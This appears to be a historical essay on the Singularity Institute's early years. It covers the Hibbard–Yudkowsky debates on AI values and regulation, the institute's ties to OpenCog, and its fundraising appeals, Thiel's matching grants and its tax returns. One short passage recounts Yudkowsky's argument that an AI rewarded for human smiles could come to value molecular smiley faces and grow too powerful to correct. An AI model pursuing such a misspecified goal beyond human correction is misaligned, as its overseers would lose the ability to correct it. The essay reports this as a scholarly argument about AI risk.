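Their deepest disagreement was over politics. Hibbard expected corporations and governments to own the most powerful AIs and to give them values such as profit and military power, unless a public movement forced governments to regulate AI. Yudkowsky was more afraid of accidents. He thought that anyone who built a superintelligence for narrow ends without understanding it would lose control of it, so people fighting over its values were fighting over "who gets to commit suicide". He challenged Hibbard to name one enforceable regulation that would help. In another message that month, Hibbard (2003) said that he did not have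 all the answers, but he wrote a draft regulation at SIAI's request.

Much of this depended on how fast an AI improved itself. Yudkowsky was worried about very fast self-improvement and was willing to treat slower kinds as a matter for ordinary politics. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who joined the discussion, also thought speed was a key point.

In the same reply, Yudkowsky admitted that he could not write any guidelines that would make a project safe unless the researchers already understood enough to have written them on their own. The institute nevertheless left its guidelines online for at least eight more years.

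In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) thought the new theory was an improvement because it no longer depended on the undefined words, but he raised several new objections. His page on the 2003 critique links to SIAI's response, but his page on the 2005 critique doesn't link to any response.

Hibbard's best point was that if humanity's wishes did not converge, Yudkowsky's AI would shut down, but other groups could still build a superintelligence by other means. Hibbard also doubted that SIAI could build one before Google, IBM or the Defense Department. If it did, he expected the US government to take over the project, as it had moved to suppress a Wisconsin professor's work on encryption in the 1970s.

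His other objections were weaker. He accused Yudkowsky of planning a "final" state for humanity, but the essay describes a starting point that people could revise. He also invoked Gödel's theorem, which shows that a consistent mathematical system of sufficient power has true statements it cannot prove. The theorem does not show that the claim SIAI wanted to prove about an AI's goals is one of them.

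### Risk chapters and OpenCog

In June 2006 Yudkowsky posted drafts of his two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, one about AI and the other about biases in human judgment. The AI chapter was on singinst.org, and he called it the "new standard introductory material on Friendly AI" in a message quoted in *Re: Two draft papers* (Hibbard, 2006). Yudkowsky (2006) replied under the same title that he no longer espoused the ideas in *Creating Friendly AI* and had moved on to "higher standards", but the institute's FAQ kept linking to that document for years.

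The chapter restarted the argument with Hibbard. In 2001 he had proposed that machines should learn to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and take that happiness as their basic value. Yudkowsky asked whether such an AI would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would be better than any human at telling a smile from a picture of one. In *Reply to AIRisk* he accused Yudkowsky of preferring "drama over reason".

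Yudkowsky answered that the AI might see the difference and not care. Its training would reward whatever matched the examples it had seen. Early on, it could not make molecular smiley faces, so nobody would have taught it that they did not count. By the time it could make them, it would be too powerful to correct. This is a good reply to Hibbard's point about recognition, because an AI's ability to tell two things apart does not determine which one it will value.

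By then, SIAI was about to make Goertzel its director of research. He had praised *Creating Friendly AI* in a 2001 quotation printed at the front of the document. A 2007 post from the institute described a research program that included MOSES, software that evolves computer programs. In *SIAI's Short-Term Research Program*, a later discussion on LessWrong, somebody asked whether SIAI had made progress on the points in the announcement. The reply linked to Goertzel's own history of his time with SIAI and to Wikipedia's article on OpenCog, which uses MOSES.

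Goertzel's approach differed from Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky's "Collective Volition" had listed directed evolution as one way to build a self-improving AI that does not keep a fixed goal, and therefore as an easy way to wipe out humanity. MOSES was only one component of a larger system, so using it was not the same as building an AI by directed evolution. But SIAI helped found OpenCog in 2008 without having published the kind of proof its 2004 policy required. It may have considered the early software harmless, or thought the policy covered only its own projects.

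In 2004 the institute presented its research as almost entirely Yudkowsky's. In its newsletter it called his theory the "cornerstone" of the AI project, published an interview with him, and asked for money to pay him. By 2008 it still presented Friendly AI that way, and Yudkowsky had written both the old introduction to the subject and the new one. But Goertzel now directed the work on building AI, which included the OpenCog project. Yudkowsky was also publishing many of his new essays on *Overcoming Bias* instead of the institute's site, including *Magical Categories* (2008), which continued his argument with Hibbard about smiley faces.

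## How the site asked for money

In May 2004 the institute was seeking $10,000 from donors toward one man's living costs. Three years later it announced a $400,000 drive to pay for its expansion. The terms of five appeals from these years survive, at least in part.

| Appeal | Matching money | Stated use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge Grant Challenge, May 2004 | $10,000 sought, $2,000 pledged | Yudkowsky's salary | Probably became the next appeal |
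| Fellowship Challenge Grant, July–October 2004 | Unknown | Fellowship | $35,000 |
| Signed book offer, August 2005 | Up to $1,000 | None given | Unknown |
| Singularity Challenge, December 2005–February 2006 | $100,000 | Staff, a second research fellow, the Summit | $200,000, including the match |
| Matching Challenge, May 2007 | $200,000 from Thiel, perhaps $50,000 more | Expansion | Unknown |

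### Paying Yudkowsky

The 2004 appeal originated in November 2002, when the Atkinses could no longer pay for Yudkowsky's fellowship. Yudkowsky told supporters that he needed about $32,000 a year to replace the stipend and free housing. A previous donor had given enough for another four months, after which Yudkowsky would live on his savings. If those ran low, he would look for a job that left him some energy for research, an outcome he said he would consider a failure. He expected little from big foundations, because their committee members were afraid of looking foolish to each other. He had more hope of individuals, or of small foundations whose founders could decide quickly by themselves.

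Yudkowsky also explained that, because he was a director as well as a research fellow, the institute would pay him only from gifts that donors had specifically released for the fellowship. The law did not require this, but it meant that ordinary donations could not fund his salary, so a separate fundraiser was necessary. The institute's tax returns are consistent with this rule. Reinhart's *SIAI—An Examination* reports notes in them saying that no public funds had gone into his research grants.

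Emerson planned the May 2004 appeal in two stages. First the institute would find major donors willing to pledge a combined $10,000. Then, for 90 days, they would match whatever other people gave, for a possible total of $20,000. All of it would go toward a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky. Even the full $20,000 would have been less than the $24,000 a year the Atkinses had paid him. Jason Joachim, already the largest monthly donor at $150 a month, made the first pledge, of $2,000.

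The same newsletter listed the donors for March and April by name and amount. Edwin Evans gave $7,000 and Mikko Rauhala $1,200. Two people made one-time gifts of $200 each, and five had pledged a combined $280 a month. If the monthly donors paid in both months, the institute received $9,160, about three quarters of it from Evans. Over a year, the monthly pledges would have brought in $3,360, roughly a tenth of what Yudkowsky had said he needed.

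According to the 2005 Wikipedia copy, *Yudkowsky*, a "Fellowship Challenge Grant" raised $35,000 between July and October 2004. This was probably the drive Emerson had planned, since the purpose and length match and the two months in between would have given him time to collect pledges. But $35,000 is well above the $20,000 maximum. Emerson may have found more matching money than he had asked for, or people may have kept giving after the match ran out. The 2011 Wikipedia copy repeats the sum, but it is a later version of the same article, so it isn't independent support. A snapshot of the institute's news page from that autumn might show what became of the appeal.

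### Small gifts and "rational philanthropy"

Emerson asked everyone who supported the institute in principle to become a regular donor, whether they gave $10 or $1,000, and linked to a page called "Why Even Small Donations Matter". Part of the reason was that an American charity that gets too little of its money from the general public can lose its status as a public charity and become a private foundation, which faces stricter rules. The public must usually provide a third of the charity's support, although 10% is sometimes enough. At the time, one donor's gifts counted as public support only up to 2% of everything the charity received over four years, so smaller gifts counted in full.

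If a charity raises $100,000 over four years from one large donor and many small ones, only $2,000 of the large donor's money counts as public support. Small gifts then have to supply about $31,300 for public support to reach a third of the total, or $8,000 for it to reach 10%. Under the one-third test, each dollar in small gifts lets the charity accept about $2.20 from the large donor. The institute used this argument with its supporters and told them it was running short of public support. That was probably the point of the page, although the wording may be later than 2004. One person had given three quarters of the institute's income over two months, so it had good reason to worry.

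Emerson's other argument was that SIAI offered "the rare opportunity for rational philanthropy". He reasoned that a gift to the institute would help with every humanitarian problem at once. He did not estimate how likely SIAI was to succeed or how much difference the money would make, though a donor would need some idea of both to compare the gift with one to a medical charity.

In 2006, one reader of Fight Aging! doubted that a contribution from an ordinary person could matter, and compared it to a single vote in a presidential election. In a passage the same reader quoted, the institute answered this doubt by writing that few people knew about the Singularity and wanted it to happen, and "we need your help because there aren't many people like you". One more contribution plainly mattered to the institute's budget, because it had nine donors in two months and a tenth would have been noticeable.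 It is much harder to say whether the extra money would change the outcome of the Singularity.

The quotation came from "Why Work Toward the Singularity". The reader also copied the page's sentence about accelerating the Singularity's arrival, which troubled a prospective donor in 2011, so it was there by 2006. In the same sentence, the institute said it also wanted to close a "window of vulnerability" during which humanity's technology grows but its intelligence does not, and to protect the Singularity's integrity. Emerson replied that some of the site was four or five years out of date and that the staff hoped to update it, but only if that was the best use of their time. He had still been sending donors to this page less than a year earlier.

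### Kurzweil's book and Thiel's first match

In an email of 30 August 2005, Emerson offered a signed advance copy of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* to anyone who gave $200. Donors could also pay in installments of at least $30 a month and get the book as soon as it was available. Kurzweil, who had joined the institute's advisory board late in 2004, would add $200 for each of the first five donors, up to a total of $1,000. Emerson described the institute's aims but not how it would spend the money. The number of people who accepted the offer is unknown.

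In the next appeal, Peter Thiel matched donations up to $100,000 from 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006, according to Timelines. Thiel had co-founded the payment company PayPal and ran an investment firm, Clarium Capital. Donors gave the full $100,000, so the drive raised $200,000, almost six times as much as the fellowship drive of 2004. Thiel joined the advisory board on 13 February 2006.

The money was no longer just for Yudkowsky. Wikipedia lists its uses as more full-time staff, an additional research fellow and the first Singularity Summit. Yudkowsky's position changed the same year. Until 2005 the institute had paid him through grants, for work that its tax returns described as "of unique relevance and value to the Singularity". From 2006 it reported all its officers' pay as salary. Officers' pay and donations both jumped that year. Pay then fell steadily through 2009, while donations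 kept growing.

A commenter on *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), an earlier draft of Reinhart's review, thought Thiel would not have become a donor if the institute had stayed in Atlanta, because donors like to meet the people they support. Another replied that Thiel could use the Internet and afford to fly. The timing slightly supports the first commenter, since the match began ten months after the move to California, but the institute was also getting better at asking for money. When Fight Aging! seemed to attribute Thiel's support to Emerson alone, Emerson wrote in to say that Thiel had been very impressed by the institute's vision and especially by Yudkowsky's work.

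The April 2006 post he was correcting praised SIAI highly. Its author wrote that since Emerson took over, SIAI had gone from a "force-of-will personal venture" to a professional advocacy group. The author also thought that Thiel's name would carry great weight with other wealthy people, and that anyone who wanted to succeed in advocacy should watch how the institute did things.

This opinion came from outside SIAI but was hardly neutral. The blog supported the Methuselah Foundation, a charity for longevity research, and noted in 2007 that the foundation and SIAI shared major donors and some volunteers. The author was well placed to judge SIAI's fundraising, and did so in the post without commenting on whether its research had improved.

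### The $400,000 challenge

On 10 May 2007 the institute announced its largest appeal of the period. It wrote on its donor page, as quoted by Fight Aging!, that it had "built the infrastructure" to expand its research, education and outreach, and that a successful challenge would "help underwrite our expansion this year". In *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"*, on the popular blog Boing Boing, Emerson instead said the money was for a long-term research program to develop such systems. Both descriptions could be true, but neither included Yudkowsky's living costs.

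Thiel pledged $200,000 in matching funds, with another $50,000 available if donors matched half of the challenge in the first 45 days. He said SIAI was making "unique contributions" on the Singularity and Friendly AI. *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge*, a 2011 appeal, quoted him as wanting to provide a forum for research on how to make AI friendly to humans.

Any matching challenge rewards giving, because each dollar brings in another, but Thiel's extra $50,000 also rewarded giving early. If the $400,000 target was to come half from Thiel and half from other donors, half of the challenge would be $100,000 in donors' gifts, and the 45 days would end on 24 June. If donors gave $100,000 by that date, Thiel would add $150,000, an average of $1.50 per dollar, compared with $1 per dollar for the same gifts in July.

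The amount Thiel added for a single gift could be much larger or smaller than the average. If donors had given $99,000 by the last day, another $1,000 would bring in $51,000 from Thiel. If they had given only $60,000, the same gift would bring in $1,000. People who gave early were therefore counting on others to give too, and had a reason to persuade their friends.

The $400,000 may instead have referred to the matching money alone. The institute had named the previous challenge that way, and in 2007 it thanked its "matching fund donors" in the plural. In that case, with Thiel supplying half, other donors would have had to give $200,000 in the first 45 days, and his bonus would have added only 25 cents to each dollar. On either reading, the match increased the effect of a donor's gift only if Thiel would otherwise have kept his money, and donors could not check this.

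No known source gives the final total. The 45-day deadline fell in the weeks for which the institute's blog posts are lost, so it may have announced the result there. It reported the success of the 2006 challenge, so the lack of a surviving report could also mean that this one fell short. MIRI has since been open about missing a fundraising goal. In *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), it reported raising $3.4 million, including $1.6 million from a matching donor, against a hoped-for $6 million.

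### What the tax returns show

According to Reinhart's review, the institute's largest known gifts in 2007 were $125,000 from Thiel, $123,000 from Robert Zahra and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell. Together they gave $323,000, most of the institute's donations that year. The list may be incomplete because, according to *SIAI Fundraising*, the figures for these years come from a section of the 2009 return on "excess donations", probably those above the 2% limit.

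Thiel's $125,000 is $75,000 less than he had pledged. He may have paid some of the pledge in another year, or other donors may not have given enough to claim all of it. If the $125,000 was everything he paid toward the challenge, donors must have missed the 45-day target, because reaching it would have cost him at least $150,000 on the first reading of the terms. Zahra and Cartmell together gave $198,000, which is $2,000 less than Thiel's pledge. They could have been the other matching donors, or people whose gifts he was supposed to match.

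The institute ended 2005 with more money than the year before, when it had about $32,450. Its 2005 return listed a year-end balance of $165,284 but apparently left out some expenses, and the next return started from $95,105. Reinhart traced the difference to the paperwork and concluded that no money was missing.

Between 2002 and 2009, the institute spent more than it took in only in 2008. Reinhart interpreted this as spending the surplus from 2007, which would fit an appeal for money to expand. Yudkowsky's base salary rose by 20% in 2008. The Summit also brought in some money, but probably not enough to pay for itself at first. Reinhart wrote that it was free until 2008, although Emerson was selling $50 tickets in August 2007. Even if all roughly 600 people at the 2007 Summit had paid, tickets would have covered less than a third of its reported cost of $101,577.

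Reinhart had expected to find a broad base of small donors and admitted, "I must have been out to lunch". The review was favorable overall, and Reinhart decided to donate. But it warned that the institute lacked the reserves to pay for a year's work and that losing a major donor would force it to cut back. In 2009 the institute reported a theft of $118,803, nearly as much as Thiel had given in 2007. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* has the returns for 2001 to 2009 available to download, but has extracted the numbers only for later years.

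The institute continued to depend on Thiel. According to notes of a February 2011 conversation with the charity evaluator GiveWell (Open Philanthropy 2011), it had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, $250,000 of it from him. He and his foundation kept giving until 2015. Edwin Evans, the $7,000 donor of spring 2004, also kept giving. In December 2010 he and Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype, started their own $125,000 matching challenge, and MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* now lists Evans among the donors who have given at least $500,000.
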